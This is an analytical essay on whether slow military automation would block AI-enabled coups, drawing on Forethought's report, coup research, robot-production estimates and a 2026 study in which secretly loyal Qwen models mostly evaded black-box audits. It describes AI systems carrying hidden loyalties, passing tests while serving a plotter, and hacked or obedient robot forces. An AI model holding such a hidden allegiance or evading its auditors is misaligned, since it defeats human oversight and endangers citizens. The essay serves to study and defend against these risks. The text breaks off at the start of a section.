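# The Military-Automation-Lag Objection to "AI-Enabled Coups"

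## The report's argument and the objection from slow military automation

The military-automation-lag objection is a reply to the claim that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state. According to the objection, a coup will need human soldiers until robots can do their work. Deploying enough of those robots would take years, giving everyone who stood to lose from a coup time to prevent one.

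Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the claim in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford that works on the transition to very powerful AI. They are more concerned with people who use AI to take power than with AI systems that take it for themselves. A coup here means an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, using force, the threat of force or the removal of legal checks. In a military coup, officers turn troops on the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the last effective checks on their own power, often after a long period of backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic checks by an elected leader. The objection is strongest against coups that rely on armed force.

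### How soldiers choose a side

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh examines why about half of coups fail and the rest succeed. He draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. He rejects the ideas that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or a rough sort of election, which the more popular side wins.

His answer is that a coup is a coordination game. Each soldier has reason to do what the others are doing, and so acts on a guess about what they will do, as a political scientist explains in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The guess matters a lot because soldiers in the middle of a coup can seldom tell whether it will succeed, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses.

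Davidson relies on this account, and explained the mechanism to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Before a coup, soldiers may loathe the government and still obey it, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who doesn't. This expectation is self-fulfilling, so plotters have to get everyone to expect the opposite. Traditionally, they take the radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them and the old government has fallen, without claiming so much that nobody would believe it. They also occupy a few buildings that everybody recognises. Because nobody then hears any opposition, nobody wants to be the first to resist. In another version, the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that they have all already agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects.

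This is also how a minority can win. Filan doubted that a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that the third would lose if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side, but said that a tenth of the army might be enough if they didn't know.

Singh models the choice with a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different place. A cruder sum shows the same logic. Suppose a soldier thinks the coup will succeed with probability $p$. Let $S$ be how much better it is to end up on the winning side than on the losing side, and let $b$ be what staying loyal is worth to the soldier whoever wins. Joining the coup then beats staying loyal when

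$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2S}$$

A soldier with no loyalty to the government ($b = 0$) joins as soon as the coup looks more likely than not to succeed. One whose loyalty is worth six tenths of the stakes joins only when 80 per cent sure of success. Once $b$ reaches $S$, a radio announcement can't persuade the soldier to join, even if it makes success look certain.

Established democracies are hard to take by force because their soldiers have a high $b$ and assume the same of each other, which keeps $p$ close to zero. Davidson said on AXRP that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a plotter in the US armed forces could not even start the conversation without setting off alarms.

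Refusal to cooperate can still undermine a coup after any fighting is over. Armies are reluctant to fire on their own civilians, and Wiblin added that the people giving the order can't be sure beforehand whether the troops will obey or turn on them. New rulers also need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

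This explains why mature democracies have seen so few coup attempts, while the world as a whole saw more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It does not make a democracy immune, however. Davidson allowed that some American soldiers might back a coup if they came to see the government as corrupt and failing.

### What Forethought argues

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing in early 2025, assume AI far stronger than the systems of the time. This AI surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It can also do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace human soldiers. They cite a widespread view among researchers and industry leaders that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They estimate that if it used computing power as efficiently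 as a human brain does, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

Even a dictator needs other people to fight, staff the ministries and keep the economy going, and those people can refuse. AI that does their jobs would remove the need for them. In the sum above, designers choose a robot soldier's $b$. Davidson thinks it possible to build machines that refuse to join a coup more reliably than people do, but the danger is that somebody powerful could choose to have them built without that safeguard.

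One of the three risk factors Forethought names is singular loyalty, an AI system's open obedience to one person or a small group above the law or the institution it serves. "AI-Enabled Coups" describes a military that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations, those robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson doubts that existing American law clearly forbids such an army, since the framers of the Constitution did not anticipate one.

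Another factor is secret loyalty, a hidden allegiance that an AI system maintains while appearing to serve its institution. The person most likely to benefit is a senior executive at an AI project, meaning a company or government programme that develops the most advanced AI. The last factor is exclusive access, where a few people have sole use of AI much stronger than anyone else's. The factors reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal machines into the army, and an executive with exclusive access could plant secret loyalties that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

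The authors then separate coups that use military AI from conventional coups and backsliding, in which AI helps with things like political strategy and surveillance but no robot has to take a soldier's place. They describe four routes of the military kind:

- Flawed command structure: the military's machines openly obey one person, who orders them to take over.
- Secret loyalties: the machines pass the military's tests but answer to somebody outside the chain of command.
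- Hacking: somebody with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else seizes some of the machines and disables others.
- Secret build-out: somebody uses AI to design and manufacture a private automated force, outside the state's military.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. A coup needs armed force, or at least the acquiescence of the people who have it.
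2. Until robots replace soldiers, that force is human, and humans can refuse.
3. Fielding enough robots takes years.
4. The build-up is visible, and opponents will use the time.
5. So a small group cannot take power this way by surprise.

Singh's account makes premise (4) stronger than it first appears. Plotters win by acting before the loyal majority learns it is a majority. Several years of public argument about who controls the robots would give officers, legislators and voters plenty of chances to learn that most people are loyal, and to make sure everyone else knew it too.

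This numbered version is a reconstruction, and its parts come from people with different purposes. Wiblin comes closest to making the whole argument. He suggested on 80,000 Hours that the main protection against an AI-enabled military coup might be that "people will see this coming". Congress has a large say in what the military buys, he said, and might be unenthusiastic about automating it until somebody had shown that a power grab was improbable. He repeated the point later in the interview as something sceptical listeners would be thinking. He is not a sceptic himself, though, and put the chance of a small group seizing control of the United States at "a fair bit higher than 1%".

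Wiblin emphasized foresight and left the pace of automation uncertain. Premise (3) draws support from specialists in military technology who were not writing about coups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a paper on what will slow the US military's adoption of AI, judges that wider use could prove harder to achieve, especially in physical autonomous systems. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, expects it to take decades before war moves faster than humans can think, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. That threshold is more demanding than having enough robots for a coup, so his timeline doesn't apply directly to coups.

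### What Forethought already grants

Davidson and his co-authors accept premise (1) for military coups, though an executive coup can make considerable progress through legal manoeuvres before anyone needs troops. On premise (2), they write that a coup today "requires convincing human soldiers to cooperate". Davidson went further in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Gus Docker, where he described a "phase shift" at the point where AI can fully replace people in the military and government. While AI only assists them, a leader still depends on their cooperation. So the spread of AI tools through an army, however fast, doesn't by itself remove the check the objector relies on.

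Premise (2) needs loosening, because a plotter would not have to wait for robots to replace every soldier. Davidson told Filan that the secret loyalty of a tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough if the rest defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers can also go along with a coup for the reasons Singh gives. In one of Forethought's conventional scenarios, officers hack an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.

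"AI-Enabled Coups" explicitly concedes part of premise (3). It says full automation "won't happen overnight", but in the same sentence predicts significant automation even in the most important institutions. It also says that every military route except the secret build-out requires the state to have already deployed military AI systems, so three of its four routes could only happen after the delay. But it doesn't concede that the delay must be long. It predicts that military competition, and AI systems doing weapons research in enormous numbers, will push armed forces to adopt the machines quickly. Davidson told Wiblin that how slowly the process will go is "a big question".

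It is also unclear what the objector should count. Davidson said on AXRP that robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification; he expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. This helps the objector somewhat, because Davidson thinks a company might find it very hard to keep hidden control over such a complicated military.

The two sides disagree most over premise (4). Forethought agrees that building a significant military force is "inherently slow and visible" today, because it takes many people a long time, but thinks AI could change this by designing and manufacturing the force without them. The premise also treats seeing the machines as the same as seeing the threat, which is a mistake even when the state builds its robot forces openly. A legislature can count the robots its army has bought, but it would find it much harder to establish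 whose orders they would follow in a crisis. If they would follow the commander-in-chief's, many people may regard that as perfectly proper.

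## How long it would take to field enough robots for a coup

Premise (3) depends on the automation lag, the time between AI becoming able to do soldiers' work and enough machines being in service to carry out a coup. During that time, engineers have to design weapons around the new AI. The armed forces have to test them, fund them and sign contracts. Factories have to build them, and units have to work out how to use them. These steps are slow for different reasons, so a sudden abundance of AI labour would shorten some much more than others.

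### Which steps AI could shorten

Weapon design would probably speed up most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what follows once AI can do researchers' work, predicts the fastest progress in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments. Engineers can develop much of a robot's control software in simulation, but to find out whether its joints survive six months of mud, they must run a six-month test or have strong grounds for relying on a shorter one.

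Purchasing involves delays that better engineering can't shorten. The same paper gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had to announce advisory meetings 15 days ahead during the pandemic. Its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because of that rule. Military purchases face a similar delay because Congress approves the Pentagon's funding a year at a time. Some channels are quicker, though. Forethought says purchases get less oversight at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. A war would probably loosen the rules further.

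Then the armed forces have to trust the machines. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had air defences able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since at least the 1980s, but have not used the automatic modes widely in conflict. One such system, the Patriot, was involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003. Scharre said armies are conservative about new weapons, partly because they can't know what works until they fight a war. He also estimated that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget.

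This is the background to his forecast that war will shift to machine speed over several decades. Together with the Carnegie Endowment's doubts about physical autonomous systems, it is decent evidence that armies adopt such systems slowly when left to themselves. It is unclear how well the forecast would hold if AI did the weapons research, which is the case Forethought considers.

### Forethought's case for a short lag

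The argument starts with the estimate of millions or billions of AI copies by 2030. To reach it, Forethought takes a projection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the largest AI company will by then have computing power of about $10^{23}$ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI is as efficient as the brain, dividing one by the other gives the number of copies:

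$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

"AI-Enabled Coups" estimates that one AI project could run between one million and ten billion AI copies. Because the copies never sleep, the paper counts them as 5 million to 50 billion human workers, compared with about 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. It concludes that the project could put more mental labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

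Whether this follows depends on where the true number of workers falls in the range. If, for illustration, 2 million of the world's researchers work on weapons, a project would need 40 million workers to match a decade of their work in six months. With 5 million it would take four years, and with 50 billion it would take a few hours. The authors think the upper end more plausible, because recent progress suggests a lower figure for the brain and because AI would probably find ways to use computing power more efficiently. The calculation assumes that the project uses all its computing power for weapons work.

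Forethought also expects military competition to speed adoption, since states already upgrade their forces for fear of falling behind, a fear that grows when weapons improve faster. Scharre accepts that this pressure exists, and cited Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster. But Scharre describes the rivalry with China as a competition over who can adopt AI well, and doesn't think the spending amounts to an arms race.

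Cost is another reason to expect rapid adoption. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them at scale. At that price, an army would have an obvious reason to want them. But the estimate is little help in predicting when an army could get them, and Forethought grants that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

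Davidson and Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, a month after the coup report. They expect rapid physical growth to start after AI's own rapid improvement and to proceed more slowly. At first, AI would direct human workers, raising physical output about tenfold within a few years. This increase would come from workers being twice as productive, organisations running three times as well, and twice as many people working in manual jobs. After that, robots would build robots, and their number could double about once a year, whereas the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

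AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by another method. It uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others, and finds that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill later discussed the case for doubling times of a week, and the limits natural resources would set, in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

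The order of these stages partly supports the objection. Humans would work under AI direction for "a few years" before the robot factories run themselves, which is about as long a delay as premise (3) requires, at least for a large force.

### What factories could deliver

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, offer a more cautious estimate. Writing for Epoch AI, they assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They estimate production in 2025, and how fast it was growing, as follows:

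| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny. As of April 2026, most humanoids couldn't do much useful work, so people bought them mainly for research or marketing.

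A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more elsewhere, although an American car plant can switch products in six to ten months. The scarcest components are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world currently makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none went to other buyers.

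Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to set off a surge in demand. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable to them.

Their wartime examples show that how fast production can grow depends heavily on the product. American fighter production grew by a quarter each year before demand surged in the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with government funding. Production of small drones for the war in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

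These figures weaken one version of premise (3). The world made more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and more than a thousand times as many drones, so a lack of factory capacity can't delay a small force for years. Any long delay has to come from making the machines good enough to fight, testing them, and getting an army to buy and trust them. For a force of hundreds of thousands of humanoids, factory capacity and the supply of gears also matter.

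### Remote control and autonomy

Counting machines in service exaggerates how far military automation has gone. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that takes over the last stretch of an attack, such as when a drone loses contact with its operator, from weapons that act alone throughout an engagement and from swarms that act in concert. For a coup, this distinction matters more than the number of drones, because a remotely piloted drone has a pilot who can refuse, and a drone whose AI only guides the final approach still needs a person to choose to attack.

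Scharre told Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that there were tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine. Most were under remote control, and they weren't really cooperating with each other. He expected autonomous swarms eventually, but as part of the same change over several decades.

The wide use of drones shows that armies will buy unmanned machines quickly in wartime, but it is much weaker evidence that they are close to doing without people. The objector should measure the time from when machines can carry out a whole operation without a willing crew to when enough of them for a coup are in service.

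### How much force is enough

Forethought says coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions", and some needed far fewer soldiers. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. None of these groups could have beaten a national army. They won because the rest of the army stood aside, for the reasons Singh gives. The coup in Gabon was reversed within days because French troops intervened and put M'Ba back in office.

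In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked for the minimum set of robots that could stage a coup, and Davidson answered that it might be "as few as just 10,000 drones". He gave no calculation to support the figure. He also assumed AI that is very good at political strategy, able to build alliances and make the force look stronger than it is. The drones would only have to seize key targets and intimidate key people.

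An estimate of 10,000 drones is believable for frightening a government, but it looks much too low for defeating soldiers who fight back. Several times that many have been used along Ukraine's front lines, which have stayed largely static, and Scharre thinks drones are one of the reasons. He also stressed that 10,000 drones that each find their own target are very different from 10,000 that work together.

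Davidson's AXRP example has a related limit. It assumes an all-machine force in which a tenth is loyal to the plotter and the rest does nothing. Suppose instead that machines make up a fifth of an army and a tenth of them are loyal. The plotter then controls 2% of the force, another 18% sits idle, and the remaining 80% is human and free to resist. The human majority might still hesitate, as it has in other coups, but the plotter would again have to persuade soldiers, which the robots were supposed to make unnecessary.

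Davidson largely accepts this. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that limited military AI might be enough for a coup, but it would be hard to explain why the existing military didn't "just seize back control after a bit of time". He thought such a coup would probably need something else, such as a sitting president who supported it and pressed the army not to intervene. That would avoid the lag, but far fewer people could stage a coup this way than with robots alone.

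Keeping power takes more machines than seizing it. Obedient robots could put down protests, but Davidson told 80,000 Hours that to outlast a general strike, the new rulers would also need machines that could do the strikers' jobs. A plotter who expected prolonged resistance would therefore have to wait until much of the economy, as well as the army, could be automated.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how the size of the force changes the delay. Suppose a production line starts at 100 robots a month, and output then grows smoothly, doubling every $d$ months. After $t$ months the total built is

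$$N(t) = \frac{100\,d}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/d} - 1\right)$$

Solving for $t$ gives the time to reach each total:

| Robots built | Output doubles every 6 months | Output doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 months | 33 months |
| 500,000 | 55 months | 98 months |

A force fifty times larger takes only two and a half to three times as long to build. With the faster growth, half of the 500,000 robots arrive in the last six months, so the force would look much less alarming for most of the build-up than at the end. By then the production line would be making nearly 700,000 robots a year. Today's supply of reducers is too small for that many humanoids.

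These times depend heavily on where production starts and when the count begins. A company that could start at 1,000 robots a month would have its first 10,000 in under seven months. But the table begins when the first robots leave the factory. If design, trials and purchasing took three years before that, the first 10,000 would be ready after 58 months with the faster growth and 69 with the slower, so doubling output twice as often would save less than a year out of nearly six.

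### A ten-year lag within thirty years

Docker asked Davidson on The Cognitive Revolution how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the next 30 years. "I would guess it's 10% or something," Davidson said. He was thinking of the United States, where he put the risk from existing political trends without AI at around 2%. The 10% is a loose guess, and in the earlier 80,000 Hours interview he had declined to give a percentage because any number would be made up, saying only that he couldn't confidently put it below 1%. It covers every route to a coup, including those that need no robots.

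His answer about the next five years depends much more on speed. He told Docker that he wouldn't see a risk on that timescale if AI weren't likely to speed up its own development. In his example, AI takes over AI research in three years and a few people control superintelligent AI in four. "Robot soldiers", backsliding or political capture follows a year later. One year is a very short time to field a robot army, even by the standards of his own work on factories, so the objection is a serious one against this version.

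The objection has less force over 30 years. If capable AI arrived in 2030 and fielding the robots took another ten years, they would be in service by 2040, about halfway through the period. The lag would have to last about 25 years to rule out the robot routes for the whole period, which is possible if Scharre's "several decades" holds even after AI takes over weapons research.

Davidson also expects the danger to pass. He thinks coups could become much less likely than they are today once AI systems that uphold the balance of power run the government and the military. On that view, a slow rollout mainly delays the dangerous years, and it lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to make the machines safe.

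## Whether opposition would form during the delay

Premise (4) is that people who stood to lose from a coup would see the robots coming and use the time to prevent it. Forethought replies that an army could automate slowly, lawfully and in public, and still end up with machines that carry out a coup. Opponents would have to notice the machines and also win control of them, and each of the three routes that use the state's own forces makes winning control difficult in a different way.

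### A head of state who asks openly

A flawed command structure does not require secrecy. In an American scenario Davidson described on AXRP, tensions with China are rising and the military is rushing to deploy AI. The president says that military AI should obviously obey the commander-in-chief, and that no drone has ever checked whether an order was legal before following it. Critics object that such an army could stage a coup, but the president, who has many supporters and a record of punishing people who push back, wins the argument.

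This president doesn't need a skilled AI adviser, because the strategy is obvious. There is also no secret to uncover, because the president claims a legitimate reason for every step. Filan pointed out that opponents who resist could be breaking the law. If the robots' obedience is arguably legal, anyone who sabotages it is arguably the one attempting a coup. Opponents also couldn't load their own AI onto the robots, because the government would control the hardware.

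Davidson expects the president to use no more force than necessary, ignoring one check after another and sending the robots to clear protests only when they get in the way. This makes Singh's coordination problem worse for the opposition, because people who would resist a coup need a moment when they all know it is happening, and the president avoids creating one.

Opponents would also have to agree on what the machines should do instead. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Forethought wants autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, but admits that people may be reluctant to trust AI with that judgement. In a constitutional crisis the two sides disagree about what the law is, so telling the machines to follow it doesn't settle the matter. Davidson suggested that the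 AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. He accepted the need for that condition, since otherwise judges who joined a coup could get the machines to support it. A rule to obey the commander-in-chief is much easier to explain, which would help a president who wanted a quick decision.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute in 2026, though not about coups, gives some evidence of how such an argument might go. Anthropic sold its AI model Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following timeline from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In late February, he gave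 Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. In March, he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In late November, Morse (2026) judged that the full court would probably grant one, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

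This gives the objection some support. Opposition formed within weeks, well before anyone could field a robot army. A supplier held to its terms at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars, and a judge ruled against the government.

But the Pentagon didn't need Anthropic's consent. Even Lin's ruling left it free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. By September, it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

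Forethought had listed terms of service among the safeguards that are hard to remove, because a government can't rewrite them alone. The government couldn't do so in this case either, but it could switch to another supplier. Contract terms will restrain a determined government only if every capable supplier insists on them or the law requires them.

The dispute is weaker evidence about coups themselves. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that AI isn't yet reliable enough, and "any lawful use" doesn't cover an illegal order. But the phrase leaves open who decides what is lawful, and the president in Davidson's scenario exploits that ambiguity.

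Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the wording came from a draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

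An army may have ordinary reasons to ask for fewer refusals, since a chatbot that won't discuss weapons is of little use to it. But a buyer that treats refusals as a defect is unlikely to insist on machines that can refuse a commander's orders.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

Secret loyalties threaten premise (4) differently, because opponents might not know there was anything to oppose. In a scenario Forethought describes, the head of an AI project replaces employees with openly obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation helps build the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Eventually, some of the later systems design or control weapons.

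By the time the army invites bids, the loyalty could have been handed down through several generations of AI systems, and the systems that carry it could work hard to pass the army's tests. A legislature might therefore inspect robots for the whole automation lag and find nothing wrong. Forethought concludes that the best chance to stop the loyalty may come well before the military buys anything.

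Davidson himself gives some of the best replies. A company that trained a secretly loyal model would leave evidence behind. Five years later, somebody might invent a better test, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. Records of the training data might also survive, and employees might have analysis tools that the plotter hadn't planned for. Davidson thinks that for most of the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, an executive who asked about the chances of success might hear "seems like you might get caught".

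The variety of military equipment would also help opposition form, because contractors' engineers or other AI systems might notice something wrong while checking so many designs. Armed forces already worry about foreign spies inside AI companies, and a search for Chinese tampering might instead uncover tampering by an American executive.

Filan's other reason for hope was that a company able to build an AI with hidden aims has grounds to fear that the AI is hiding aims from the company too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could keep some of its tests secret from the AI. But he accepted that a plotter would need to get its AI into the military faster than its competitors, and that a company worried about its own AI might hold back.

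A long lag therefore helps with detection. Suppose, for illustration, that old models stay in storage and that each year there is a chance $q$ that a new test exposes one. The chance of exposure within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, the chance is 27% after three years and 65% after ten. If $q$ is 2%, the chance is 6% after three years and 18% after ten. The length of the lag therefore matters a great deal only if the tests are reasonably good and outsiders can run them. Davidson expects a plotter to lock the old models away to keep outsiders from testing them.

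### How well audits work so far

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models with a hidden loyalty and measured how often auditors could find it. They altered three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The altered models behaved as ordinary assistants unless a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on. In those cases, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of test conversations with this trigger, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

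The audits were black-box, meaning auditors could prompt the model but couldn't examine its internal workings. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew and tried five prompting methods, with 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
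| As above, and what triggers this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that conducts its own test conversations. At the first three levels, it couldn't reliably tell the altered models from unaltered ones. When it knew both the politician and the trigger, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. Even then, the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so a suspicious answer proved little by itself.

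The bottom row of the table is more encouraging than it looks. Asking a model about its loyalty worked in 10% to 17% of responses, or three to five out of 30, and an auditor can ask many times. A coup investigation would also start with a short list of suspects, beginning with the executives of the company that trained the model. However, direct questioning worked no more than 3% of the time on versions trained on a smaller share of harmful examples.

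Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When harmful examples made up 12.5% of the data, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. At 6.25%, three of five were harmful, and at about 3%, one of three was.

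These numbers are tiny. At 12.5%, the sample would contain about a dozen harmful conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. One correct warning is still enough to start an investigation, but the people hiding a loyalty may also control who sees the data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this check altogether.

Applying these rates directly to a military system would be a mistake. The models were small, and encouraging a user is far simpler than planning a coup or passing a loyalty to a successor. The loyalty was also so narrow that it seldom showed during an audit. A broader loyalty might give auditors more to find, but a better-funded attacker might hide it more skilfully.

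Auditors who can examine a model's internals may do much better. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments in which researchers with that access recovered some hidden objectives, and others in which simple probes detected planted behaviour. The type of audit matters a lot for premise (4), because an army that only questions the finished product has little reason to trust a clean result.

### Hacking the machines

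In Forethought's example of the hacking route, a president keeps exclusive access to the best hacking AI, uses it to hack the army's robots when the legislature resists, and imposes martial law. Forethought accepts that this couldn't happen with today's forces, which have too few autonomous machines.

The variety of military systems is again the objector's best reply, but it protects the army only if the systems fail independently. Suppose an army has ten types of robot and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 1 in 600 chance of breaking into five or more types. If all ten types rely on one piece of software with a 10% chance of a usable flaw, the attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking into all of them.

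Forethought worries about something close to the second case. If one AI project is far ahead in weapons research, its AI may design most of the army's systems and reuse the same software across them, especially if the work is rushed. Slower automation would leave more time to build separate systems and repair flaws.

Opponents are also in a better political position here than against a president who makes open demands. They can call for better security without identifying a plotter or accusing anyone of disloyalty, because every army already wants to keep foreign hackers out. Forethought recommends using powerful cyber AI to secure critical systems before the machines are widely deployed. Several parties would monitor that work, since someone looking for flaws to repair could keep some secret and exploit them later.

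### What opponents could do with the time

Davidson and his co-authors want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which may be well before the robots are in service. They argue that agreement is easiest while nobody knows who will be able to take power, because even powerful people then have reason to fear someone else doing it. Starting early therefore matters more than having a long lag. Opponents who wait until a particular president demands a loyal army will also have to fight that president's supporters.

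Divided command, which brings back people who can refuse orders, is the most direct answer to such a demand. Forethought suggests keeping the existing hierarchy, with junior officers each controlling a small group of machines, so that a general would need human subordinates to command a large force. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

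Using several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one company's systems, if the suppliers are independent. Five robot manufacturers would offer little protection if AI from the same project designed all their products. Davidson suggested that two AI companies could audit each other's models, and that one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

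The Pentagon uses several AI suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). But a choice of AI systems on a portal is very different from independent control of weapons.

Audits would have to begin inside the AI projects, years before the army bought anything. Forethought recommends that independent auditors see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code that produced them. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it, though this wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

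Off-switches would be the last resort if audits failed. Forethought wants them to be simple, remote and under human control, so that they work whatever the AI has learned. But whoever holds the switch can also disable the machines that would defend the government, which is half of what a hacker needs to do. Armies may also resist off-switches because they don't want AI to shut down during an operation. Defense News reported that the judges who upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI doing so. Giving the switch to several of the army's own officers would ease some of that concern.

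More tentatively, Forethought suggests a firm ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human troops could put down an insurrection by people. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the situation where a coup is most likely to need force. A president might still claim that protesters were working for an invader, so Forethought wants independent teams to test how the weapons handle such cases before deployment.

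## Routes to power that do not wait for a robot army

Human soldiers who can refuse orders protect a democracy only if a plotter needs them to act. Premises (1) and (2) assume every plotter does. Forethought describes three ways to take power before the state has replaced its soldiers with robots. A president could remove the checks on their own office, officers could trick a human army into standing aside, or a company could build its own force.

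### A president who already holds office

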